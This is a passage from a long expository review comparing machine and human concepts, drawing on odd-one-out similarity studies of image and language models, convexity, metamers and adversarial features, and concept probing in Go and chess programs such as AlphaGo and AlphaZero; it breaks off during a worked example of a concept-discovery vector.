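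The evidence on image and language models fits the first prediction only at a coarse level. Both types of model separate dogs from cars, but they arrange individual dogs differently. The prediction about theoretical concepts seems right for new concepts, but the natural latents theorem suggests that old ones need not disappear. Wentworth and Lorell argue that if an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and a new theory explains the whole connection between them, the new theory's variables will determine any natural latent of the old one. An advanced system could therefore still work out the temperature of a gas, however strange its physics.

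Whether two learners develop the same specialised concepts depends mainly on whether they do the same activity. People may lack a machine's specialised concepts only because they have never done what the machine does. If so, the concepts would be unfamiliar to people, but there would be no reason to think people couldn't learn them.

### Olah's curve

DelRivo illustrates his argument with a chart by Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks. The chart shows Olah's conjecture about how easy models are to interpret as they become more capable. Simple models, such as a formula with three variables, are easy. Somewhat stronger models are harder because they cannot express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more like ours, so interpretation becomes easier. Beyond human ability, it becomes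 harder again because models learn better concepts that people do not have.

Some findings fit the middle of the curve. Image classifiers of modest ability often rely on texture where people rely on shape, and researchers found a neuron that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. CLIP, which learned from a much wider range of material, had a neuron that responded to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to the written word "spider". But CLIP also learned from text, so its clearer concept may come from human language rather than greater ability. Muttenthaler and colleagues' comparison of image models counts against the idea that agreement with people simply rises with ability, since it had almost no correlation with the models' accuracy.

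The curve also treats ability as a single scale, with human concepts at one point on it. But a system could reach human performance with different concepts that work just as well. A network can mistake a panda for a gibbon because of noise too faint to see, an error few small children would make, which suggests that weak networks don't just have poorer versions of our concepts. A program can also be far better than people at one task and far worse at another, so different parts of the same system might sit at different points on the curve.

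The final decline matters most for whether people can learn machine concepts, but it has the least support. DelRivo expects it for theoretical concepts but thinks it unlikely for perceptual ones. Agreement scores between networks cannot test it, because they do not measure how well people understand either network. A better test would train a series of increasingly capable models on one task, explain a concept from each to people, and measure how well those people apply it to new cases. If people did worse with concepts from the strongest models, the decline would be real, though longer teaching might still make up the difference.

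## How closely models match people on images and words

Networks can agree with one another without agreeing with people, so researchers also compare models with people directly. Because they can't directly observe a person's concept of a dog, they give a person and a model the same task and compare the answers. With enough answers, they can infer which things each treats as similar. Representational alignment is the degree to which two systems judge the same things to be similar and the same things to be different.

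### An odd-one-out trial

Suppose someone sees photographs of a lizard, a leaf and a dog, and has to pick the one least like the other two. She will probably pick the leaf, since the lizard and the dog are both animals. The task doesn't require naming or explaining anything, so researchers can also use it with a network that can't produce language.

Researchers usually infer the network's choice from its activations. For example, a layer might have two neurons, one that responds to animals and one that responds to the colour green.

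| Picture | Animal neuron | Green neuron |
|---|---|---|
| lizard | 1 | 3 |
| leaf | 0 | 3 |
| dog | 1 | 0 |

We score the similarity of two pictures in this network by multiplying their activations neuron by neuron and adding the results. The lizard and the leaf score 1 × 0 + 3 × 3 = 9, the lizard and the dog score 1, and the leaf and the dog score 0. The lizard and the leaf are the closest pair, so the dog is the network's odd one out. This differs from the person's choice, even though one of the network's neurons correctly detects animals, because colour adds more to the score.

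Odd-one-out accuracy is the share of trials on which a model's choice matches a person's. Guessing would score about 33%. A model can't get a perfect score, because people don't always agree. *VICE* (2022), which describes a method for analysing such choices, gives the example of a suit, a flamingo and a car. Many people would pair the suit with the car because both are manufactured, but someone thinking about bright colours might not. For the largest collection of human choices, researchers estimate the highest achievable accuracy at about 67%, so 60% is a fairly good score.

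Researchers can put the question to a multimodal language model, which accepts pictures as well as text. The prompt in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) contains three pictures and instructions to answer A, B or C and to ignore the background. *From photos to sketches* gave the task to people and deliberately left out any advice on how to choose. If a model would otherwise have sorted the pictures by their backgrounds, telling it to ignore them may hide a real difference between the model and people.

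### From choices to a map

Most of the human data on objects come from the THINGS database, which has photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. These can form about 1.06 billion sets of three. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) reported judgements on 1.45 million of them, or roughly 0.13%, and the collection has since grown to 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people.

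The simplest way to turn choices into similarities is to count. If a cat and a dog appear together in eight trials, and people pick the third object in seven of them, their similarity is 7/8. But 1,854 objects make about 1.7 million pairs, so even with 4.7 million trials each pair comes up only about eight times on average.

Researchers therefore fit a map, or embedding, that pools information from all the trials. A program gives every object a list of random coordinates and adjusts them until they predict people's choices well. In one common version, the probability that people will pair *a* with *b* and leave out *c* is

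exp(*S*ₐᵦ) / [exp(*S*ₐᵦ) + exp(*S*ₐ꜀) + exp(*S*ᵦ꜀)],

where each *S* is a similarity calculated from the coordinates. If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities of choosing the three pairs are 67%, 24% and 9%.

The map can also predict people's choices for sets of three that nobody has judged. In a small study of words, *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), 3,600 judgements were enough to build a three-dimensional map of how similar people found the words. The map correctly predicted 75% of the choices that the researchers had not used to build it, which was also how often participants agreed with one another.

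For larger maps, researchers often require every coordinate to be zero or positive, and most to be zero. Each object then has only a few properties, none of which can cancel another out, and many coordinates correspond to something a person can name, such as "food-related" or "round". Researchers call these coordinates dimensions.

### Objects in language models

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to language models, some of them multimodal, in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out judgements about 1,854 objects from the models and used them to derive maps with 66 dimensions. The maps were stable, predicted the models' choices, and grouped objects in ways that resembled human groupings. Du and colleagues could also interpret the dimensions. The maps matched patterns of activity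 in brain regions that respond especially to faces, bodies or places. According to Xinhua (2025), the Chinese news agency, the multimodal models matched human choices better than the others did.

Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them. Their results are good evidence that these models can sort everyday objects much as people do, but weaker evidence about how the models do it. A model could learn which objects people put together but distinguish between them in a different way.

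More recent language models also match people well. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* asked people and models to rate how similar pairs of things are, and compared the ratings. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were highly but not perfectly aligned with people, and several much smaller models also did well. But the models did not easily reproduce the differences between individual people. A high score on this type of test therefore means that a model resembles the average of many people, whose concepts may vary more than the model's answers do.

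### What the choices depend on

A person and a network might both pair a lime with a leaf, the person because both come from plants and the network because both are green. To detect cases like this, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, made one map from the 4.7 million human judgements and another from the choices of VGG-16, an image classifier trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They computed VGG-16's choices on 20 million sets of three from the activations in its next-to-last layer. The human map had 68 dimensions and the network's had 70.

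Twelve people labelled the network's dimensions after looking at pictures that scored high on each. Many of the labels were familiar, such as "green", "round" and "food-related". Two raters who didn't know whether a dimension came from people or the network then judged whether it concerned what things are, how they look, or a mixture. Most of the human dimensions concerned what things are, while the network's more often concerned appearance or a mixture. Other networks had the same bias, though it was smaller in CLIP, which had also learned from text.

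Across all pairs of objects, the similarities in the two maps had a correlation of 0.55. The best-matched individual dimensions reached 0.80, but even close matches covered different things. One of the network's dimensions seemed to represent animals, yet some photographs of animals scored very low on it, while cages and wire mesh scored high. Another seemed to represent string but also included objects unlike string, perhaps because they were thin and curvy.

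Mahner and colleagues first examined the network's dimensions with standard tools for explaining networks, such as heat maps that show which parts of a picture matter most. These tools seemed to confirm the labels. The mismatches became clear only when the researchers looked for pictures that scored high on a human dimension and low on the matching network dimension, or the reverse. Anyone who names a machine concept after looking only at its best examples could miss similar mismatches.

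Finally, they removed one dimension at a time to find out which ones each choice depended on. People and the network often agreed on both the choice and the dimensions behind it, but in a sizable fraction of cases they made the same choice based on very different dimensions. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) describes a related test of how many human choices a model still predicts when half of its 50 dimensions are set to zero.

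Whether a dimension reflects appearance or meaning is partly a matter of opinion, and the two raters agreed on only 82% of the dimensions. However, an independent check based on text embeddings showed the same bias. Mahner and colleagues also point out that people may rely mainly on appearance when they first recognise an object. The bias they found concerns judgements of similarity, for which people have time to think about what the objects are.

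### Training networks to agree with people

People can group things at several levels, telling one breed of dog from another but also recognizing that a dog and a fish are both animals. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found that image models were especially bad at broad groupings. They then trained the models further, in three stages, to agree with people.

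1. They took a large image model and used the human choices from THINGS to learn a linear transformation of its activations (plus a constant shift). After the transformation, this "teacher" matched 61.7% of human choices on test data, close to the ceiling of about 67%.
2. The teacher judged ten million new sets of three pictures. For each set it gave a probability for every possible answer, so that its judgements reflected how unsure people would be.
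3. Other image models learned to reproduce the teacher's judgements.

To test the results, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new human choices at three levels.

| Type of trial | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| three things from broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| three things from the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| two things from one category and one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

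Some models seem to do better than people because the right answer in this test is the one most participants chose, and a model that reliably gives the most popular answer can be right more often than a typical person. Two of Google's multimodal models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as, or slightly better than, the stronger image models did before the extra training, but clearly worse than the models that received it.

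The extra training also made the models' uncertainty correspond more closely to how long people took to answer. On the broad trials, the correlation between the two rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5.

In one image model, lizards were originally close to some plants and fruits because of their texture, colour or background. After training, they were closer to other animals. The imaginary network that paired a lizard with a leaf shows that such a change may require only giving more weight to a concept the network already has. If we multiply the network's animal activations by four, the lizard becomes (4, 3), the leaf stays at (0, 3) and the dog becomes (4, 0). The lizard and the leaf still score 9, but the lizard and the dog now score 16, so the leaf is the odd one out.

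Something similar was probably true of the teacher, because a linear transformation can mix and reweight activations but can't add information about a picture that they didn't already contain. Muttenthaler and colleagues found in their 2022 comparison of image models that a transformation learned from one set of human judgements improved agreement on two others, so it wasn't just fitted to particular choices. The models in that study represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. A low odd-one-out score can therefore mean either that a model lacks a distinction people make or that it gives it little weight, and we have to look inside the model to tell which.

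The extra training also made the models better at some practical tasks. They improved at learning a category from a single labelled picture in 32 of 40 cases, and they handled unusual pictures better. This could mean that human groupings are generally useful and not just conventional. However, people also chose the categories in those tests, which would give an advantage to a network that grouped things as people do. Muttenthaler and colleagues add that human judgements contain mistakes and vary between individuals and cultures, so perfect agreement with them may not always be desirable.

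### Categories and typical examples in language

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether the embeddings of more than 40 language models reflect human categories, including the differences in typicality that prototype theory describes. They used ratings from three classic psychology studies, which covered 1,049 items in 34 categories.

Shani and colleagues first tested whether the models divide words into the same categories as people. They used a program to sort each model's word embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories, then scored how well the clusters matched the categories, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. Every model scored above chance, typically about 0.55 at its best layer. BERT, a fairly small model that reads a whole passage at once, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its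 size that were trained to predict the next word.

Shani and colleagues also asked whether the items people consider more typical of a category have embeddings closer to that of the category's name. For example, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most of the models that predict the next word. The layers that best separated categories were worse at capturing typicality. The researchers conclude that language models have roughly the same category boundaries as people but miss much of the structure within each category.

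This result is based on the distance between two embeddings, which may be a poor guide to what a model has learned. "Robin" and "bird" appear in different kinds of sentences, and their embeddings have to encode grammar and style as well as meaning. A model could encode typicality in a direction that has little effect on the overall distance, just as the lizard network encoded "animal" but sorted by colour. The study also left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because it needed access to their embeddings.

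Shani and colleagues' third question was how people and models trade compression against nuance. A few large categories are easy to store but lump different things together, while many small ones keep the differences at a higher cost. Shani and colleagues measure the combined cost as

ℒ = *I*(*X*; *C*) + β × *D*.

The first term is the number of bits that an item's category reveals about which item it is. *D* is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category, and β is the weight on *D*. With β set to 1, the clusters from the models' embeddings always had a lower total than the human categories. Shani and colleagues infer that language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" concepts because they are useful for flexible reasoning.

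This comparison is biased against people. Human categories have no embeddings of their own, so Shani and colleagues measured their spread in the models' embeddings. The clustering program is designed to minimize spread in those same embeddings. Suppose a model places four words on a line at 0, 1, 9 and 10. The program will group 0 with 1 and 9 with 10, which gives a spread of 0.25. If people group 0 with 9 and 1 with 10, the spread is 20.25. Both groupings have two categories of two words, so the first term is 1 bit either way, and the totals are 1.25 and 21.25. People might have a good reason for their grouping, and might even find it more compact in their own minds, but the formula would still give it the higher, and therefore worse, total.

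The human categories may still be richer than the clusters. The clusters' lower score mainly shows that human categories are not the tightest clusters in a model's embeddings, as was already clear from the imperfect match in the first test. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between a model's score and its performance on a general knowledge test, so the measure doesn't seem to capture anything that makes a language model more capable.

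*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion. It examined the representations that language models form while working out a concept from the surrounding text. These representations converged on a shared structure largely independent of context, predicted human judgements well, and closely matched patterns of brain activity. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that the way researchers obtain a concept from a model can strongly affect how human it looks.

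### Smell, touch and movement

Language models learn what a rose smells like only from what people have written about it. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared human representations of 4,442 words with those of the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, covering emotion, salience, mental imagery, the senses and bodily movement. For example, people can say how strongly they associate "rose" with smell or "kick" with the legs, and a model can answer the same question.

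Both models matched people well on aspects of meaning unrelated to the senses or movement, and less well on aspects related to them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. The study links the improvement to GPT-4's additional training on pictures, which also seemed to help with related aspects such as touch and how easily people can imagine a thing. This is plausible, since a picture of a cactus suggests what it would feel like. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways too, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of pictures.

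These results give some support to Fazi's view that shared experience matters for shared concepts, but they also show that a lack of experience affects some parts of a concept more than others. For example, a language model's concept of a rose can match ours on romance but differ on smell. *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* suggests adding sound to such comparisons by building representations from recordings associated with each concept. The paper predicts that language, vision and hearing will matter to different degrees depending on the concept and the task. Sound would presumably matter a good deal for "thunder".

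### Convex regions

Researchers at the Technical University of Denmark compared the shapes of concepts. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that we can think of human concepts as regions in a space where similar things are close together, and that natural concepts form convex regions. A region is convex if the straight line between any two points in it stays inside it, as in a disc but not a crescent. In an article for the university, Jensen (2025) compares a convex region to the area inside a rubber band stretched around a group of similar ideas. Convexity would make learning easier, because anything between two known cats would also be a cat.

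In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) looked for convex regions in networks trained on photographs, speech, text, body movements and images of blood cells. They measured convexity in two ways. In the first, they took two inputs that a network put in the same class, marked ten points on the line between their activations, and fed each point through the remaining layers. The score is the share of those points that the network put in that same class.

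The second measure allows for curved spaces. It links each input to its ten nearest neighbours and finds the shortest path along these links between two members of a class. If four other inputs lie on the path and the network puts three of them in the class, the score is 0.75.

Both scores were well above chance in every type of data, and training a network on a specific task generally raised them. In the final layer, however, the first type of convexity is mathematically guaranteed. That layer gives each class *k* a score *w*ₖ · *z* + *b*ₖ and chooses the class with the highest score. If "cat" has the highest score at two points, it also has the highest score at every point between them, because each class's score there is a weighted average of its scores at the two ends. The results for the earlier layers are therefore more informative, although some convexity is unsurprising there too,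 since other common parts of networks also encourage it, as Tětková and colleagues explain.

Networks tended to recognise a class more reliably after specialised training if the class was more convex beforehand. Jensen quotes Lars Kai Hansen, who led the research, as saying convexity might be a useful indicator of what a model can learn. But the correlations were only 0.22 and 0.24, so convexity accounted for about 5% of the variation in how reliably the networks recognised different classes.

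The study collected no human data, so it compares networks with Gärdenfors's theory, not with people's actual concepts. Even if the theory is right, a convex region has the shape of a human concept but not necessarily the contents of one. It could include lizards and leaves but exclude dogs. The study also examined only classes that people had labelled, so it doesn't show whether a network's unlabelled groupings are convex.

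### The same answer for different reasons

The 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues argued that image classifiers rely on useful patterns people don't notice. In one experiment, the researchers added faint noise to a picture of a dog, for example, so that a network classified it as a cat, and then labelled the picture "cat". They did this for the whole training set and trained a new network on the result. Most of the labels would look wrong to a person, but the new network classified unaltered pictures much better than chance. It must have learned something from the noise that also helps to identify real cats.

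In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) asked whether such patterns are real features of the world or artefacts of how networks process pictures. Lens flare, the bright spots that a camera can add to a photograph, is one such artefact. It reliably indicates that a strong light was near the edge of the picture, but the spots are not in the scene itself. If a network's patterns are like lens flare, they can help it predict labels without being real features of cats.

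Different networks might produce the same artefacts because they process pictures in similar ways, just as many cameras produce lens flare because they have glass lenses. So the fact that networks with different architectures can use the same patterns doesn't prove that the patterns are real. Even if some of these patterns are artefacts, as Buckner suggests, people who understand their cause might still learn something from them. A photographer, for example, can use lens flare to work out where the sun was.

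Another way to find differences is to look for things that a model treats as identical and people don't. People also see some different things as identical. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look exactly like pure yellow light, because both have the same effect on the three types of colour receptor in the eye. Scientists call such pairs metamers. The robin's original and altered activations in the toy bird layer were metamers, because the next layer only added up each set and got the same sum.

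In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Jenelle Feather and colleagues (2023) generated metamers for models of vision and hearing by starting with a natural picture or sound and constructing another that produced nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of the model. When they matched activations at a late stage, people often couldn't recognise the result at all. Some changes to the models made their metamers easier for people to recognise but did not eliminate the gap between people and models.

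Metamers that were hard for people to recognise also tended to be hard for other models, so each model seems to be insensitive to some differences that affect both people and other models. Part of the mismatch with people therefore comes from the quirks of individual networks, not from a general difference between human and machine concepts. Metamers are also very unlikely to appear in ordinary photographs, so a model can have metamers that people don't recognise and still agree with people on all the images it is normally given.

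Researchers can ask a language model for the reason behind its answer. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues (2025) used puzzles made of coloured grids and built around simple concepts such as inside and outside. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. Beger and colleagues checked both the model's answer and the rule it stated.

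Suppose the shape inside another shape turns red in every example. The intended rule is "the inside shape turns red". But the inside shape is also smaller than the one around it, so "the smallest shape turns red" could give the same answers. The two rules give different answers only if a grid also contains an even smaller shape that isn't inside another.

When the models received the grids as text, some matched human accuracy, but their rules relied on surface patterns more often than people's rules did. When they received the grids as pictures, their accuracy fell sharply, though they often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Judging the models by accuracy alone therefore overestimated their similarity to people on text and underestimated it on pictures.

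Newer models solve many more puzzles of this general kind, so these results may not apply to them. But their higher scores don't show whether they use the intended rules, because a shortcut often gets the same score. Stated rules are also imperfect evidence, since a model may not have used the rule it gives and people can't always explain their choices.

### Testing the methods on one case

We can compare these methods by asking whether each would expose a classifier that recognises birds by the texture of their plumage.

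| Method | Would it expose the reliance on texture? |
|---|---|
| Odd-one-out accuracy | Probably not with ordinary photographs, since texture and shape would usually lead to the same choice. |
| Comparing dimensions | Yes, if the pictures include something like a feather duster. |
| Convexity | No, because the region of feathery things can be just as convex as the region of birds. |
| Metamers | Probably, since a picture of plumage with no bird in it might produce the same activations as a bird. |
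| Asking for a rule | Only if the system can state a rule and it is the rule the system uses. |

The methods that would distinguish a human concept from a machine's substitute use unusual pictures, for which the two lead to different answers. These methods would be less useful for finding a concept that people lack altogether, because people chose the objects, words and puzzles in these studies, and a machine could have a concept that doesn't affect how it responds to any of them.

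## Chess and Go: strategies no human taught

A concept that only a machine has is more likely to show up in a game than in a test on pictures or words. A program that beats every human player must be doing something they don't, and there is a complete record of its moves. It may only be calculating further ahead, or it may also be grouping positions in a way that no player has thought of, which players can then try to learn.

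### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol.

Go players count lines from the edge of the board. A stone on the third line mainly secures territory along the side, while a stone on the fourth line mainly builds influence towards the centre. Lee had a stone on the fourth line, and AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to it, on the fifth. Players often press down on a third-line stone like this, because the opponent gets only a thin strip of territory in return. Pressing down on a fourth-line stone gives the opponent a wider strip, which players conventionally considered too much to concede.

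Players who later studied the game generally explained Move 37 as a good trade. Lee got his territory, but AlphaGo's stone worked with its other stones to give it more influence over the centre. Schut and colleagues call the move a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had. If the usual explanation is right, that knowledge was fairly modest, since AlphaGo was giving different weights to territory and influence, concepts that every serious player already has.

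AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play Move 37, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. The move was unusual because it was both very unlikely and good. The low probability alone is less remarkable than it sounds, because more than 300 points are empty at that stage of a game and most are bad moves that a professional would never consider.

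AlphaGo could estimate what a human would play because it had first learned from human games. Beheim (2025) points out in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* that only later programs learned without such games, although "Hybrid social learning" suggests that AlphaGo's unconventional style came from self-play with little or no reliance on them. AlphaGo had a good model of human habits, and its search and its games against itself led it to override them, so Move 37 does not show what a program would do if it knew nothing of those habits.

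AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, is a better test of what a program can find without people. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that it won 89 games to 11 against the version that beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in 2017. After his defeat, Ke said that computers were telling humans they were "completely wrong" about Go.

### Human play after AlphaGo

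Game records suggest that professionals had to abandon less of what they knew than Ke's claim implied. "Hybrid social learning" describes research that compared the moves in 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Human moves had been matching the program's choices more and more often for centuries before there was a program to copy, and the agreement rose steeply once such programs became publicly available in 2017.

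Professionals also improved. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of moves stayed fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off about two points higher. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

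Other things changed in those years too, but a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues suggests that the programs were responsible. Go players doing military service in the Korean army, who had no access to the new software, didn't improve significantly, while their peers did.

In 2023, Shin and colleagues published a larger study of 5.8 million moves that professionals had played between 1950 and 2021. They assessed how good each move was and whether it was novel, meaning that earlier games didn't contain the same sequence. After superhuman programs arrived, players made better moves and departed from known sequences more often, and the novel moves tended to be good ones. This is some evidence that players had learned more than a list of recommended moves, since copying a list would not help much in a position it doesn't cover.

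However, Shin and colleagues used a Go program to judge the quality of the moves, so professionals who had studied with such programs would score better partly because they had come to play like them. The measure is mostly fair, because the programs are stronger than people, but it can't distinguish a player who understands a move from one who plays it only out of habit.

Players pick up habits from authorities. Beheim describes a reply that had become popular by the early 1990s and had a respectable record. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, singled it out as poor, and it disappeared from professional play. Players might adopt or drop a move on a program's advice in the same way.

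Beheim's study of 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024 found that AI had only a modest and short-lived effect on the distribution of opening moves. He takes this to suggest that people and programs had converged, and that the change was gradual. But his analysis concentrates on the first two moves. Players could open as before and still play quite differently in the middle of the game, where Move 37 came.

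*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026) calls games a rare example of machine-discovered strategies shaping how people solve problems. Go players have benefited from such strategies, but game records don't show whether the players learned new concepts. To find out, researchers have to study a program's internals as well as its moves, and most of that work has been on chess.

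### How AlphaZero learns chess

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network takes a chess position and outputs a probability for each possible next move, along with a prediction of the game's result. The search explores how the game might continue, using the network to evaluate the positions it reaches. It produces new move probabilities, which are usually better than the network's original ones.

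The network starts with random weights, and all its training data come from games AlphaZero plays against itself. Gradient descent adjusts the network to predict the final result of each game and the probabilities the search produced. Suppose the network gives a knight move a probability of 10%, but the search finds that the move wins a pawn and raises the probability to 60%. Training then pushes the network towards 60%, in this position and in others it represents similarly. The improved network then makes later searches better.

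McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, repeated this process for a million training steps and looked for human concepts in the network along the way. They probed for 116 concepts they had programmed themselves, such as whether a player has both bishops. They also probed for parts of the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, uses to score positions, including measures of king safety and of how freely the pieces can move.

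Simple probes could at least partly read many of these concepts from the trained network. They did much worse on the raw board and on the untrained network, so training must have made the information easier to read. For many concepts, the probes' accuracy stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose rapidly.

McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of a position from human concepts alone. When they used only the number of pieces on each side, the best-fitting weights settled close to the values in chess books, where a queen is worth about nine pawns. Material mattered from early in training, while king safety and mobility became important later. Beginners also learn what the pieces are worth before they learn subtler things.

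These results show that the concepts are present in AlphaZero and correlate with its judgements, but not that AlphaZero uses them. Schut and colleagues tested this in their 2023 preprint with puzzles from the Strategic Test Suite, which groups positions by theme. When they shifted AlphaZero's activations slightly in the direction for a theme, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. The effect was largest for the directions that best captured their themes. So at least some of these directions count as concepts even if a concept must be something the network uses.

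AlphaZero learned many of the same concepts as people without seeing a human game, presumably because those concepts help any player win. Its designers gave it the rules and a particular kind of network, but neither contains the idea of king safety. This overlap is strong evidence that a system trained only on results need not have concepts entirely foreign to people.

AlphaZero's opening play developed differently from that of human players, though. In games recorded between 1400 and 1800, White nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and other openings became popular only gradually. AlphaZero started with all 20 possible first moves about equally likely and narrowed them down. It also came to prefer different moves in different training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, Black has two main replies that many players today consider equally good. In two of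 four training runs, AlphaZero gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and in the other two it gave the second reply a similar probability. A preference that people don't share may therefore be an accident of one training run.

### Are the later layers more alien?

McGrath and colleagues found that probe accuracy often stopped rising about halfway through the network and sometimes fell in later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues report a much sharper decline in another network and conclude that its later layers drift towards "alien representations".

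Lomasov and colleagues probed a chess network that plays at grandmaster level without any search. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 270 million weights. Unlike AlphaZero, which learned from its own games, it was trained to predict Stockfish's evaluations. They probed it for six concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are advanced squares where a knight is hard to dislodge. The probes' accuracy reached about 85% in the early layers, but by layer 15 of 18 it was typically between 50%, the score expected from guessing, and 65%.

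Lomasov and colleagues also tested the network on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, so memorised openings are of no use. Experts labelled 240 Chess960 positions. Probes trained on standard chess did worse on these positions by 1 to 12 percentage points, depending on the concept and the type of probe. Lomasov and colleagues infer that the network relies more on memorised patterns than on an abstract understanding of the concepts. The drop could also come partly from the probes, which may have picked up features of standard positions that are unrelated to the concepts.

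The decline in the later layers has a simpler explanation than alien concepts. The network has to output a judgement of a move, and it can discard the reasons once it has combined them. Suppose an early layer represents nine human concepts, each of which counts either for or against a move, and a later layer keeps only the total. All nine are equally important, independent of one another and as likely to be favourable as not. A probe on the early layer could identify each concept with 100% accuracy. On the later layer, the best possible guess is that a concept was favourable if the total was, and this is right only

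½ × (1 + 70/256) ≈ 64%

of the time. (The fraction 70/256 is the probability that the other eight concepts split evenly, so that the ninth decides the total.) In this example accuracy falls from 100% to 64%, although the network contains nothing but human concepts and their sum.

The information might also still be present in a form that the probes don't detect. Two of Lomasov and colleagues' three probes used only the transformer's activations at the token that represents the move. The third used the activations for the whole position, but it performed worse overall, so its results can't establish whether the information is still there.

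Human concepts faded in the transformer's later layers, but this doesn't seem to be inevitable in a strong chess program. Schut and colleagues tested concepts from the same puzzle collection in late layers of AlphaZero, and the directions they had found correctly distinguished 90–92% of new examples. For Stockfish's concepts, the figures were 73–77%. The two studies used different networks and somewhat different tests, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable.

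Low accuracy can even mean that a network is closer to human judgement than the formula it is compared with. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score made its worst errors. In 12 of them the probe's estimate was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula doesn't allow for this, because a separate part of the program works out exchanges of pieces. McGrath and colleagues think AlphaZero's network looks ahead a little and takes the loss of the queen into account, as a human player would.

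AlphaZero's later layers may still contain concepts that humans don't have. McGrath and colleagues also split the network's activations into recurring patterns without using human labels, and most of the patterns in later layers remain unexplained. To show that one of these patterns was a new concept, researchers would have to find out what it responds to and how the network uses it.

### Searching for what people don't know

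In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) aimed to find concepts without starting from human labels, select those that were useful and new, and teach them to some of the world's best players.

They first checked whether AlphaZero's games contain anything that human games lack. They ran 17,184 positions from human games and 17,184 from AlphaZero's through the network, and counted the independent directions that the activations covered. In layer 19, near the end of the network, the human positions covered 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's covered 8,269. For the raw boards, the counts were nearly equal, at 730 and 728. This suggests that the network represents something extra in AlphaZero's games, but a direction is not the same as a concept, and we can't tell from the count whether the extra directions matter.

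Schut and colleagues looked for promising positions by comparing two versions of AlphaZero from late in its training. The stronger version had an expected score of about 61% against the other. Where the two chose different moves, the stronger one had probably learned something the weaker one hadn't.

For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference, for example that the preferred line makes the pieces more active. They looked for a vector *v* that scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected one after every move *t*:

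*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻,

where *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the network's activations in the two lines. If AlphaZero seems to be avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the inequality is reversed. Many vectors can satisfy these conditions, so the method chooses the one whose entries have the smallest total size, ignoring signs. Most entries are then zero, which makes the vector sparse. (A vector of all zeros also satisfies the inequality, so in practice we need to require some positive margin.)

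A layer with three neurons can illustrate this.

| | Preferred line | Rejected line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| after one move | (2, 1, 5) | (1, 1, 5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| after two moves | (3, 1, 4) | (1, 2, 4) | (2, −1, 0) |

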